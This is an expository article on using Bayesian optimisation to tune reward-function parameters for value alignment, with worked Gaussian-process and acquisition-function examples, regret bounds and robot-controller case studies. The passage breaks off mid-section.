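# Bayesian optimisation of reward function parameters for value alignment

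## Reward parameters and why they are expensive to test

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a reward function gives the result a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to get high scores more often. Training produces a policy, which is the rule the system uses to choose its actions or outputs and is usually a large neural network. Most reward functions contain numbers that people must choose, such as the weight on a penalty or the threshold for a bonus. These numbers are the reward parameters, written θ (theta). Value alignment, the aim of making AI systems act on what people actually care about, depends on them because a capable policy will pursue a badly weighted reward as competently as a well-weighted one. Bayesian optimisation is a method for choosing reward parameters when each test takes a lot of time or computation.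 It fits a statistical model to the few results available and uses it to pick the next setting to test.

### One weight, and what it takes to change it

Suppose a company trains an office assistant. The assistant earns 1 for a finished task and loses w for every intrusive action, such as interrupting the user or opening a private file:

R = (1 if the task is finished, otherwise 0) − w × (number of intrusive actions)

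With w = 0, training will favour an interruption that raises the chance of finishing by even one percentage point. With w = 0.2, the interruption has to raise the chance by more than twenty points. With w = 2, the penalty for a single interruption exceeds the reward for finishing the task, so the best policy never interrupts, even when the user is about to pay for the wrong flight. A sensible w lies somewhere between 0 and 2, but the company can't determine where from the formula alone.

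*Pulse* (Zhuang, Liang and Ren, 2026) comes close to this case with a real system. It trains a monitoring agent that watches another agent work and can halt an action that conflicts with the user's known preferences. The agent was trained twice on the same data, changing only the reward for a wrong interruption, from 0 to −1. The penalty cut interruptions from 557 to 346 and raised the share that were right from 68.4% to 81.2%. These figures imply that it removed about 110 wrong interruptions and about 100 right ones. Task scores still rose by two to three points on both benchmarks, so the trade seems to have been worth it. But the comparison covers only two values, and a penalty of −0.5 might have kept more of the right interruptions.

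Each of those two values needed its own training run. The reward function does its work during training. Once the policy is in use, editing w changes nothing, and the only way to see what a different w does is to train again. This makes the choice of θ a two-level problem:

- Inner level: train a policy on the reward function with parameters θ.
- Outer level: choose the θ whose trained policy gets the best score.

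In what Li, Tan and Wang (2026) call the reward design problem in *Beyond Scripted Search*, the task, training algorithm and final metric are fixed, and the designer looks for the reward function whose trained policy does best on the metric. Their search covers whole reward programs. A narrower version also fixes the reward's components and searches only over their intensities, a distinction that *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) makes explicit. Bayesian optimisation fits the intensities most naturally, since they are ordinary numbers.

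The outer level needs a separate measure of performance because rewards under different θ are not comparable. An assistant that finishes every task with one interruption per task earns 1.0 per task when w = 0 and 0.8 when w = 0.2, with no change in its behaviour. If the outer level looked for the highest reward, it would always set w to zero. In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) handle this by blending a primary reward, which records whether the agent did the task, with hints from a designer, such as distance to the goal. The inner level trains on the blend, and the outer level scores the policy on the primary reward alone. If a hint makes the policy worse at the task, the outer level can reduce that hint's weight to zero.

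### Intended value, measured score and prediction

Three quantities are easy to run together here.

The intended value, V(θ), is how good the resulting behaviour is by the standard people actually care about. Nobody observes it in full.

A trial is one expensive test of a setting θ, which usually means training a policy with that setting and scoring the result. The measured score, J(θ), is the number the trial returns.

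The surrogate, a statistical model that takes little compute to run, predicts J at untested settings θ. Each prediction consists of a best guess μ(θ) and a standard deviation σ(θ). The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions.

Repeating a trial at the same θ can give a different J because training and testing both involve chance. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) models each result as an underlying average plus random noise, and uses the surrogate to estimate the average. More trials average out the noise and improve the estimate, but they don't reduce the gap between J and V.

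*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows how far apart J and V can be. The researchers trained a coding assistant on vague requests, with a reward that subtracted 0.1 for each question the user could not usefully answer and 0.5 for each question that would require extra work from the user. A further term rewarded following the user's stated preferences. They also trained a version on task success alone. The two versions had similar task scores, 56.3 for the full reward and 56.8 for task success alone. But the share of sessions that put little burden on the user was 75.6% with the full reward and 42.5% with task success alone. An outer level that used task score as J would have chosen the version trained on task success alone, by half a point, even though it burdened users much more often.

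The task score in this example is a proxy, a measurable or learned quantity that a search optimises in place of the intended value. Proxies can also fail less visibly. *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards* (Agarwal, Liang and colleagues, 2019) trains a system to answer questions by writing small database programs, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. If the question is which nation won the most silver medals, a program that looks up the most gold medals also earns 1 when the same country leads both columns, so the reward is the same whether the program is right by understanding or by luck. Sometimes the proxy is itself a learned model. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) tunes the weights that spread reward over the individual words of an answer, to maximise the output of a network that predicts human approval. The surrogate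 there models the network's output, and the network models people's judgement, so the surrogate is two steps removed from V.

### What one trial costs

Testing a reward function in a simulator mostly takes computing time. Li and colleagues timed every candidate reward on a machine with four graphics processors, and the average ranged from 9 minutes for a single traffic junction to 134 minutes for a pair of simulated hands handling a kettle. They allowed up to 128 candidates on most tasks, which would take nearly twelve days for the kettle task if the trials ran one after another. During the search they trained each candidate with only one random seed, and they repeated training with other seeds only for the winners.

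Trials on a physical robot usually cannot run side by side because there is only one machine. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies that used Bayesian optimisation on hardware and found that most tuned fewer than ten parameters. They estimated that this typically takes tens of experiments, whereas deep reinforcement learning may need millions of interactions. Most of this work tunes a controller's settings directly, with no training run inside the trial. Tuning the weights of a linear-quadratic regulator is closer to reward design. Engineers calculate this controller from a weighted sum of penalties, such as those for straying off course and for using the motor, so the weights are in effect reward parameters. The inner level is then a quick calculation, and nearly all the time and effort goes into running the machine.

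Testing reward parameters takes a lot of compute when the model being trained is a language model. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports 60 to 72 hours on four graphics processors (GPUs), or 240 to 288 GPU-hours, for one reinforcement learning run on a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) reports 42 hours on 64 GPUs for its main run, or about 2,690 GPU-hours. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours for each early comparison, 16,000 for each later one and 100,000 for the largest run. Fifty trials at 288 GPU-hours each would take 14,400 GPU-hours, which a well-funded group can manage. At 16,000 GPU-hours each, they would take 800,000, about twice what Khatri and colleagues report for their whole study.

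Shorter trials use less compute, but Khatri and colleagues found that training methods that look better with little compute can end up worse with more. To address this, they fitted a curve to the early part of a run and extrapolated, which worked well for their stable recipes. However, their curves compared training methods on maths problems, and I would not assume that extrapolation also ranks reward weights correctly.

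Faster chips do not reduce the human time that trials require. Stenger and colleagues stress short experiments for exosuits and prosthetic legs because a person has to wear the device through every trial. With an assistant, somebody has to read and judge the outputs. Sun and colleagues avoided most of this work by using a small language model to simulate the user during training, and kept real people for a follow-up study. Trials then need little human time, but the simulated user adds one more proxy between J and V.

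### Why there is usually no gradient to follow

Neural networks learn by gradients: calculus gives the direction in which to adjust every weight, and training takes many small steps that way. It is hard to tune θ like this because we would need to know how J changes when w rises slightly, and w affects J through an entire training run, with thousands of updates and randomly sampled actions. The result is often a count of successes, which jumps from one whole number to the next. As Li and colleagues put it, the objective has no analytic form; one can only train and measure. The slope could be estimated by running a baseline trial and one extra trial for each parameter, but with ten parameters a single step would take eleven trials, and noise may swamp the small differences between them.

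Gradients are sometimes available. Agarwal and colleagues built one method that differentiates through a single training update and another that uses Bayesian optimisation. The gradient method needed much less compute and scored somewhat better on their tasks, but it requires a smooth objective, so it could not directly optimise the accuracy they cared about. The Bayesian method could, and it took 384, 512 and 2,064 trials on three tasks. Those trials used small models; at 288 GPU-hours each, 2,064 trials would take nearly 600,000 GPU-hours. Gupta and colleagues also obtain gradients, by assuming that training settles at a fixed point and working out how that point shifts as the reward changes. Gradients are hard to beat where such assumptions hold, but when J comes from a person's verdict, a physical machine or a training pipeline that nobody can differentiate, the only information available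 is the settings tried and their scores.

### Learning the reward from people

For many tasks, such as giving a helpful answer, nobody can write down a formula for the reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback learns the reward from people's judgements instead. The policy produces pairs of outputs, people pick the better one in each pair, and a network called the reward model learns to give higher scores to the outputs people pick. The policy then trains to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

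The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry formula. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(a person prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The probability that a judge picks one output over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scored output 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible under the formula. Adding 5 to every score changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons determine the gaps between scores but not the zero point. The formula also assumes a single scale for everybody. If half the judges prefer short answers and the other half prefer long ones, the reward model will score both about equally, and its scores won't show the disagreement.

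A reward model is a proxy, and it is most reliable on outputs like those people have compared. Training pushes the policy towards whatever scores well, which may be something no judge has ever seen. Designers therefore often add a KL penalty, which keeps the policy near its starting point. The policy then maximises

average r(output) − β × KL(policy, starting policy)

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's current probability to its starting probability. It is zero when the policy has not changed. The best policy under this objective multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. If one output scores 1 point above another, its relative odds grow by a factor of 2.7 when β = 1 and by a factor of about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

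So β, like w, is a reward parameter that someone has to set. Zhuang and colleagues include such a penalty in *Pulse*. Khatri and colleagues leave it out of their base recipe and note that reports from other large training runs do the same. Khatri and colleagues used maths problems with checkable answers, where a policy gains less reward by drifting towards outputs that a learned judge misrates.

Learning the reward does not remove the two-level problem. Gradient descent fits the reward model's millions or billions of internal weights to the comparisons, but β, the penalties and the balance between several reward models can still be tested only by training a policy. *PARL* (2023) explicitly treats learning from human feedback as a two-level problem, in which the lower level trains a policy and the upper level evaluates it. It notes that changing the reward also changes the evidence for judging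 that reward, because the evidence is the trained policy's behaviour.

### Four views

Researchers who accept all of this still disagree about how to use a small number of trials. Some would choose a measured outcome and tune θ against it directly. Others distrust any fixed metric and want to learn the objective from people's comparisons. A third group thinks it is a mistake to look for one best reward when many fit the evidence equally well, and tries to map all of them. A fourth accepts a learned model of value but wants to optimise it cautiously where its predictions are uncertain. Much of the disagreement is about whether J still tracks V after a search has optimised J heavily, and whether the surrogate's σ is accurate at the settings the search reaches.

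## How Bayesian optimisation chooses the next setting to test

The four views differ on what a trial should measure and how far to trust the results, but their methods mostly use the same procedure to decide what to try next. It was in use before anyone applied it to reward functions, and it is common in industry. Stenger and colleagues report that Google's tuning service, Vizier, has used it on more than 70 million problems. This section describes the simplest case, in which every trial returns one number J(θ) and higher is better. The procedure can also work with people's comparisons.

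### The loop

1. Set a range for each parameter and run a few initial trials spread across it.
2. Fit the surrogate to all the results so far.
3. Score the untested settings with an acquisition function, a formula for how useful each would be to test, and pick the highest.
4. Run the trial there.
5. Add the result to the data and go back to step 2.
6. Stop when the budget runs out or another trial promises too little.
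7. Choose which setting to report.

For d parameters, Stenger and colleagues recommend about d + 4 initial trials, placed at random or in an evenly spread pattern. A larger first batch uses up trials that could have been placed better using the surrogate. They also rescale every parameter to the range 0 to 1 and the scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the same default assumptions suit many problems.

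Step 3 is itself an optimisation problem, but solving it takes little compute. A computer can evaluate the surrogate at thousands of settings in the time it takes to start a training run, and the acquisition function has gradients even though J does not.

Most people stop after a fixed number of trials. They then need to choose carefully which setting to report, because the highest score may be due to luck. If ten settings were equally good and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of ten scores would be about 0.15 too high on average. Stenger and colleagues therefore report the tested setting with the best predicted average. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, also allows an untested setting if it has the best prediction of all, which suits people who can tolerate some risk.

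### Fitting the surrogate

Write f(θ) for the underlying average score at θ, and s² for the variance of the noise in each trial. Before any trials, the Gaussian process gives f at each setting a normal distribution, usually with mean 0 and variance 1 on the rescaled scores. The kernel k gives the correlation between the values at two settings. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

k(θ, θ′) = exp(−‖θ − θ′‖² / 2ℓ²)

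Here ‖θ − θ′‖ is the distance between the settings and ℓ is the length scale, which controls how quickly the correlation fades. With ℓ = 0.3, settings 0.2 apart have a correlation of 0.80, settings 0.6 apart have 0.14, and the two ends of a unit range have almost none.

Once there are results, Bayes' rule gives the posterior, which is again normal at every setting. Brochu, Cora and de Freitas (2010), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions*, write its mean and variance as

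μ(θ) = **k**ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ **J**

σ²(θ) = k(θ, θ) − **k**ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ **k**

**J** is the list of scores, **k** is the list of kernel values between θ and each tested setting, K is the table of kernel values between every pair of tested settings, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the observed scores, usually with the most weight on trials near θ. The variance is its prior value minus the amount the trials explain.

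The scores **J** do not appear in the second formula, so for a fixed kernel σ depends only on where the trials were. A surprising result therefore leaves the same uncertainty as an expected one. The scores affect σ only when someone refits the kernel.

The noise term s² stops the mean from passing exactly through every score. If s² is too small, the surrogate fits random variation in the scores, and if it is too large, the surrogate smooths over real differences between settings. Stenger and colleagues suggest testing one setting several times at the start to find a realistic range for s².

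The length scale ℓ usually has to be estimated from the data too. The simplest method, maximum likelihood, picks the values of ℓ and s² that make the observed scores most probable. With only a few scores, this can give implausible values, so many practitioners add a prior that favours reasonable ones. They may also replace the squared-exponential kernel, which assumes that f is extremely smooth, with a Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions. Some kernels for reward functions compare the rewards themselves instead of the raw parameters.

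### Two trials of a penalty weight

The office assistant in the earlier example loses w for every intrusive action. Suppose the company limits w to between 0 and 1 and has run two trials, which scored 0.5 at w = 0.2 and −0.3 at w = 0.8. Scores are scaled so that the surrogate has mean 0 and variance 1 before any trials. The kernel is squared-exponential with ℓ = 0.3, and the noise variance is 0.01.

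The correlation between the two tested settings is exp(−0.36/0.18) = 0.135, so K + s²I has 1.01 on its diagonal and 0.135 off it. Multiplying its inverse by the two scores gives weights of 0.545 and −0.370. The predicted mean is therefore

μ(w) = 0.545 × k(w, 0.2) − 0.370 × k(w, 0.8)

At w = 0 the kernel values are 0.801 and 0.029, so the mean is 0.436 − 0.011 = 0.43. The variance is 1 − 0.641 = 0.359, so the standard deviation is 0.60. The same steps at other settings give the μ and σ columns below. The remaining columns show the values of three acquisition functions.

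| w | μ | σ | Probability of improvement | Expected improvement | Upper confidence bound (κ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 1.62 |
| 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 1.33 |
| 0.6 | −0.07 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| 1 | −0.28 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.92 |

### Acquisition functions

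An acquisition function has to balance testing settings that look good (exploitation) with testing settings about which little is known (exploration).

Harold Kushner proposed the oldest rule in 1964, for problems with a single parameter. It tests the setting with the highest probability of beating the best score so far, J⁺:

PI(θ) = Φ(z), where z = (μ(θ) − J⁺) / σ(θ)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and φ below is its density. This rule's weakness is that it counts a tiny gain as much as a large one. In the example, the probability of a gain peaks at just over 50% at w = 0.16, where the predicted mean is 0.502 and the score to beat is 0.5. Testing there would use a whole training run on a setting close to one the company has already tried. Kushner's remedy was to require a minimum gain, large at first and smaller later. Requiring a gain of 0.1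 moves the choice to about w = 0.03, so the result depends heavily on the minimum someone picks. Brochu and colleagues quote a similar warning from Donald Jones that the search stays local if the required gain is too small and is slow to refine anything if it is too large.

In the 1970s Jonas Močkus and colleagues, working in the Soviet Union, proposed counting the size of the gain as well. Frazier derives their rule from a thought experiment. Suppose one trial remains, and afterwards you must report a setting you have tested. If the new score is higher than J⁺ you gain the difference, and otherwise you gain nothing. The average gain is the expected improvement:

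EI(θ) = (μ(θ) − J⁺) Φ(z) + σ(θ) φ(z)

At w = 0, z is −0.124, and the formula gives −0.074 × 0.45 + 0.599 × 0.396 = 0.20. At w = 0.2 it gives only 0.04, because the predicted mean is higher but the value is nearly known, so a large improvement is unlikely. Jones, Matthias Schonlau and William Welch combined expected improvement with a Gaussian process under the name Efficient Global Optimization, in a 1998 paper that made the method popular.

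The thought experiment assumes scores without noise. With noise, J⁺ may be high by chance, so Brochu and colleagues replace it with the highest predicted mean among the tested settings. In the example, this lowers the target from 0.50 to 0.49, which makes almost no difference.

Current software often maximises the logarithm of expected improvement instead. The logarithm peaks at the same setting, so in exact arithmetic the choice would be identical, but a computer can find the peak more easily. If a setting's predicted mean is 40 standard deviations below J⁺, its expected improvement is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. A region of zeros has no slope, so a gradient-based search that starts there cannot move. The logarithm at the same setting is about −808 plus log σ, which the computer can store, and it has a usable slope. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box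 Gittins Index* (2024) separates two possible reasons why the logarithm does better in practice: more stable arithmetic and different gradients. *Derivation of Closed Form of Expected Improvement for Gaussian Process* (2024) notes that the BoTorch and Optuna libraries both use the logarithm, but that the SMAC3 library uses the name "logEI" for an expected improvement computed after taking logarithms of the scores.

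The upper confidence bound is simpler:

UCB(θ) = μ(θ) + κσ(θ)

This rule scores each setting by an optimistic estimate of its value, and κ sets the degree of optimism. Testing the setting with the highest score either finds a good setting or corrects the surrogate where it was too optimistic. With κ = 2, the rule again chooses w = 0 in the example. Changing the plus to a minus gives the lower confidence bound, which cautious methods use.

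Thompson sampling draws one random function from the posterior and tests the setting where that function is highest. The chance that a setting is tested next therefore equals the surrogate's probability that it is the best. Several draws usually give different settings, which a group can test in parallel. Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, point out that with the usual kernels nobody can draw the whole function exactly, so software approximates it, for example on a finite set of settings.

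Expected improvement gives a trial credit only if the tested setting itself turns out well. But a trial can also be useful because it changes the predictions elsewhere. The knowledge gradient counts this:

KG(θ) = average of (highest μ after testing θ) − (highest μ now)

To estimate it, a computer draws a simulated result at θ from the surrogate, refits the surrogate, records the new highest mean, and repeats this many times. A trial with a poor score can still be useful if it shows that another setting is better than previously estimated. Frazier reports a small advantage over expected improvement when scores are exact and a substantial one when they are noisy. This method needs more computation in step 3, but that hardly matters when one trial takes days.

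A related family of rules picks the trial expected to remove the most uncertainty about the optimum. As a starting point, Stenger and colleagues recommend one of these, max-value entropy search, for noisy problems with few parameters, and log expected improvement for problems with many parameters and little noise. Reward tuning usually looks like the first kind of problem. In a benchmark of ten simulated controllers, expected improvement and max-value entropy search did about equally well, and the upper confidence bound did slightly worse. Comparisons on single applications have not shown that any one rule is best in general.

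Expected improvement, the knowledge gradient and the entropy rules are all optimal if the next trial is the last, because they account only for that trial. Planning several trials ahead is possible in principle, but Frazier judged in 2018 that the errors and extra computation introduced by the approximations often outweighed the gain.

### Why the next test has no penalty

After two trials, expected improvement over the range from 0 to 1 is highest at w = 0, so the next step is to train an assistant with no penalty for intrusive actions.

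The settings w = 0 and w = 0.4 are both 0.2 away from the good result, which adds 0.436 to the predicted mean at each. The poor result at w = 0.8 lowers the mean by 0.152 at w = 0.4, but by only 0.011 at w = 0, which is further away. That distance also makes the prediction at w = 0 more uncertain. Since w = 0 has both a higher mean and a larger standard deviation, any rule whose score increases with both will rank it above w = 0.4.

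The next setting to test depends on the length scale. With ℓ = 0.1, the poor result has no effect on the model's predictions on either side of w = 0.2, and expected improvement has two equal peaks, near w = 0.07 and w = 0.33. Two trials are not enough to determine the right length scale, so the choice between almost no penalty and a moderate one depends on an assumed length scale.

The next setting to test depends on the score at w = 0. If that score is 0.3, the mean at w = 0.4 rises from 0.28 to 0.35, and the next test goes there. If it is 0.8, the mean at w = 0.4 falls to 0.08, and expected improvement is highest at w = 0 again. The search would then use its next trial to confirm that the assistant does best with no penalty.

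Whether that would be a discovery or a mistake depends on what J measures. The calculation uses two scores, a range, a kernel and a noise level. It includes nothing about interruptions or private files, and w = 0 is just the left end of an interval. If J counts only finished tasks, removing the penalty may well raise it, as it did by half a point in Sun and colleagues' coding-assistant experiment. If J also reflects how users felt about being interrupted, the trial at w = 0 is a fair test and will probably score badly. If the trial involves real users, it may also burden them.

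A company that knows it will never deploy an assistant without a penalty should build that into the search, either by starting the range at 0.1 or by giving the surrogate a prior mean that is low near zero. A person has to notice that this knowledge is missing, because the surrogate has no data from which to infer it.

### What regret bounds promise

Can anyone guarantee that such a search will succeed? The standard answer uses regret, which is the score lost by testing θ_t in trial t instead of the best setting θ*. Cumulative regret adds this up over T trials:

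R_T = Σ (f(θ*) − f(θ_t))

If R_T / T falls towards zero, the average trial approaches the best possible score, and the best trial is at least as good as the average one. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, proved the first guarantees of this kind for the upper confidence bound with common kernels. Their argument has three steps:

- Choose κ large enough that, with high probability, f lies within κσ of μ at every setting and in every trial.
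- The regret of a trial is then at most 2κσ(θ_t). The optimistic estimate at the chosen setting is at least as high as the one at θ*, which in turn is at least f(θ*), so the loss cannot exceed the width of the interval at θ_t.
- Testing where σ is large provides information and reduces σ. The total information that T trials can provide about f has a ceiling, γ_T, so σ cannot stay large at the tested settings for ever.

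Together these steps give a bound on R_T that grows like κ_T √(T γ_T). For the squared-exponential kernel, γ_T grows very slowly with T, so the average regret goes to zero. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020) reports that Thompson sampling has guarantees of the same order.

The bound gives little information about a short search. With 101 possible values of w, the kernel and noise level from the example, and 90% confidence, the bound on average regret after 50 trials is still above 2, on a scale where f has a standard deviation of 1. Settings picked at random would usually do better. The theoretical value of κ also leads to more exploration than seems useful. It is 4.4 for the third trial, but Srinivas and colleagues got better results in their own simulations after dividing κ² by five, which would lower κ here to about 2.

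The theorems' assumptions matter more than their constants. The main theorem requires f to be a random draw from the Gaussian process in use, with a known kernel and known noise. A second theorem drops the random draw and instead assumes a known limit on how rough f is, as measured by the kernel. This second theorem needs a κ above 180 by the third trial, which is so large that the predicted mean has almost no influence on the choice. In practice, people estimate the kernel from the same few scores that guide the search, which neither theorem covers.

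Regret also measures loss in f, the average of the measured score J. A search with zero regret has found the θ that maximises f, but the theorem has no term for the intended value V.

### More parameters

Assuming only that the score cannot change faster than some rate C as θ moves, Brochu and colleagues give the number of trials needed to guarantee a result within ε of the best as (C/2ε)^d for d parameters. With C = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 5 trials for one parameter, 25 for two and nearly 10 million for ten. A Gaussian process partly avoids this growth by assuming more about f. In the bounds of Srinivas and colleagues, γ_T for the squared-exponential kernel grows like (log T)^(d+1), so the guarantee still weakens rapidly as parameters are added.

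Frazier's tutorial gives about 20 parameters as the usual limit for Bayesian optimisation, and Doumont and colleagues cite studies in which simple implementations did worse than random search when there were more than ten parameters. Since 2024, however, several groups have found that poor default length scales caused much of the difficulty.

Random settings lie further apart as the number of parameters grows. They are typically about 0.4 apart with one parameter, 1.3 with ten and 4 with a hundred. With a length scale ℓ of 0.3, the correlations at those distances are 0.40, 0.0001 and effectively zero, so in ten dimensions a trial at one random setting does almost nothing to help the surrogate predict the result at another. In *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024) changed only the prior on the length scale, shifting it towards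 longer length scales as the number of parameters, d, grows. Scaling ℓ in proportion to √d restores the correlation in ten dimensions to 0.40. With the new prior, standard Bayesian optimisation beat specialised methods on several realistic problems.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Standard Gaussian Process Can Be Excellent for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* that, across eleven benchmarks, the squared-exponential kernel often did poorly while Matérn kernels did consistently well. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) traces one cause of poor performance to the fitting step. If the software starts from a short length scale, the gradient it uses to improve the fit vanishes, so it cannot move to a better value.

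Long length scales assume that changing one parameter alone changes the score gradually, but reward parameters can break this assumption. The score may jump at the penalty value where the office assistant stops interrupting altogether, and a smooth surrogate would model this jump as a gradual change.

Doumont and colleagues used a linear model, the extreme case of smoothness. In its plain form it failed on many problems because a linear model's predictions and uncertainty are both greatest at the edges of the range, so the usual acquisition functions always pick a setting with at least one parameter at its limit. On two benchmarks, the search tested only settings with every parameter at its minimum or maximum. For penalty weights, that would mean switching each penalty either fully on or fully off. Mapping the settings onto a sphere, which has no edges, removed the problem. The linear model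 then matched the best methods on tasks with 60 to 6,392 parameters and a budget of 1,000 trials. The researchers do not claim to know why it works so well, but they suggest that the search may stay local, where almost any function is close to linear.

Stenger and colleagues recommend giving each parameter its own length scale by default, because some parameters matter more than others. Tang, Muthyala and Paulson (2026), in *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions*, show that there is often too little data to determine these length scales. For the usual kernels, the length scales affect the fit to the scores only through the distances between pairs of tested settings. Ten trials give 45 pairs, so with more than 45 parameters there is always a way to change the length scales without changing the fit, but the change can alter the predictions at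 new settings and therefore the choice of the next trial.

One study compared separate length scales with a single shared one and kept the rest of the method the same. On random functions of 100 parameters, the shared length scale reached better median results even though the true length scales differed. Separate length scales did better only in the most extreme tests, including one where the true values could differ by a factor of up to 199. On six realistic problems, the shared version was clearly better on two, while slight evidence favoured separate length scales on one.

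These benchmarks mostly allow 1,000 trials, which would take 288,000 GPU-hours at 288 GPU-hours per trial, the low end of the language-model training runs described earlier. None of these papers directly tests tuning ten reward weights in 50 trials, which involves fewer parameters but far less data. The finding most likely to carry over is that a surrogate should have few adjustable parts when there are few results to fit them to. Reducing the number of parameters to search helps more, where prior knowledge allows it. Stenger and colleagues describe robotics work in which a kernel built from simulations reduced a search from 50 parameters to two.

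## The view that reward parameters should be tuned against a measured outcome

On the first of the four views, a reward function is only a tool for producing good behaviour, and its parameters are hyperparameters, like the learning rate. Developers judge a learning rate by whether the trained system works, not by whether the rate is true, and they should choose w for the office assistant in the same way.

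Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto gave this idea its standard form in 2009 as the optimal reward problem. They separate the reward R, from which the agent learns, from a fitness function F, which scores the agent's whole history of actions and results. The best reward parameters are

θ* = the θ that maximises the average of F(h), where h is the history of an agent that learns from R_θ

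Using F itself as the reward is often not the best choice for an agent with limited time, memory or knowledge. An agent that earns reward only for finished tasks may finish almost none early in training, so it has little to learn from. A bonus for partial progress can then raise F, even though F contains no such bonus.

The theory assumes that F is given, but in practice a search has only the measured score J, so how well this view holds up depends on the choice of J.

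### Two sets of weights for one robot arm

Controller tuning shows the argument most clearly. Marco, Hennig and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic LQR Tuning Based on Gaussian Process Global Optimization*, tuned a robot arm that balances a pole on its hand. They scored each two-minute experiment with a fixed cost, where lower is better:

J = average over time of (xᵀQx + uᵀRu)

Here x contains the pole's angle and speed and the hand's position and speed, and u is the acceleration that the controller commands. The matrices Q and R are the performance weights, which set the penalty for each kind of movement. A standard calculation produces the controller from a linear model of the arm and a second set of weights, the design weights. The search changes only the design weights.

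If the linear model were perfect, the best design weights would equal the performance weights, because the calculation would then minimise J exactly. The model is not perfect, so the researchers started from the performance weights and searched for better ones. They ran five initial experiments, then used an entropy rule to choose 20 more. The experiments took under an hour of balancing in total. The researchers then repeated the search with a pole twice as long but kept the linear model of the short one.

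| | Weight on pole speed | Weight on hand speed | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance weights (starting point) | 100 | 200 | 1.12 with the short pole; unstable with the long pole |
| Best found, short pole | 0.5 | 140 | 0.76 |
| Best found, long pole | 162.5 | 0.5 | 0.059 |

With the short pole, the cost fell by about 32%, measured in five new experiments. The best design weights put almost no penalty on the pole's speed, although the performance weights penalise it heavily. With the long pole, they put almost no penalty on the hand's speed instead. The researchers' preferences were the same in both searches, but the design weights had to compensate for different errors in the model, so they shouldn't be read as what the researchers valued. In both cases one weight ended at the bottom of its allowed range, so a better setting may lie outside that range.

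Marco and colleagues still had to decide a lot themselves in these experiments. Some controllers made the arm unstable, so they stopped the experiment and entered a made-up cost, 3.0 in the searches over two weights and 5.0 in a search over four. The four-weight search reached a cost of 0.040 with the long pole after 46 trials, about a third below the two-weight result, but only after they had restarted it twice to adjust the kernel settings and the cost assigned to unstable controllers. They had also chosen Q and R, with heavy weights on speed because they wanted quiet motion.

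This last choice is the most serious difficulty for the view. The search removed the need to guess the design weights, but J has weights of its own, and no experiment on the arm could show that they were right. Supporters can reply that the remaining judgement is easier, because an engineer can watch an arm and say whether it moves too much, whereas few could guess that a weight of 0.5 on the pole's speed would make the arm move less. The reply works well for a pole, where J covers nearly everything that matters. For an assistant, J may be as hard to write down as the reward.

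### One score or several

Most hardware studies use a single score. Of the 110 studies that Stenger and colleagues reviewed, 57 used the basic method without extensions. Ten added constraints that only an experiment can check, seven searched for trade-offs between several objectives, and three used people's preferences. Sixteen tried to keep every trial safe, which matters more on a machine that can break than in a simulator.

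Tuning against a single score can go badly wrong if the score leaves something out. Stenger and colleagues give the example of tuning a controller to use as little energy as possible. The best setting is zero for every gain, so the machine does nothing. The usual remedy is to limit the tracking error, which is the gap between where the machine is and where it should be. The search then minimises energy among settings that are likely enough to stay within the limit.

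One common way to do this is to fit a second surrogate to the constrained quantity and multiply expected improvement by the probability that a setting meets the limit. In the office assistant example, expected improvement after two trials was 0.20 at w = 0 and 0.12 at w = 0.4, so the next trial would have trained an assistant with no penalty. Suppose the company also counts users' complaints, and the second surrogate gives a 30% chance of staying under the limit at w = 0 and 80% at w = 0.4. The products are 0.06 and 0.096, so the next trial uses w = 0.4 instead.

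A constraint is often easier to defend than a weight because it has a meaning outside the formula. A manager can argue about "no more than one complaint per hundred sessions" without knowing how training works. But a constraint covers only what somebody thought to count, and this kind of search may still break the limit during trials, because only the final setting has to respect it.

### Using unseen tasks to filter out luck

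Agarwal and colleagues were early to apply the idea to rewards for learned policies, in 2019. Their problem was the one in the silver-medal example, where a program earns full reward for reaching the right answer by the wrong route. They multiplied the original reward of 0 or 1 by a weighted sum of features, so that some successes would count for more than others:

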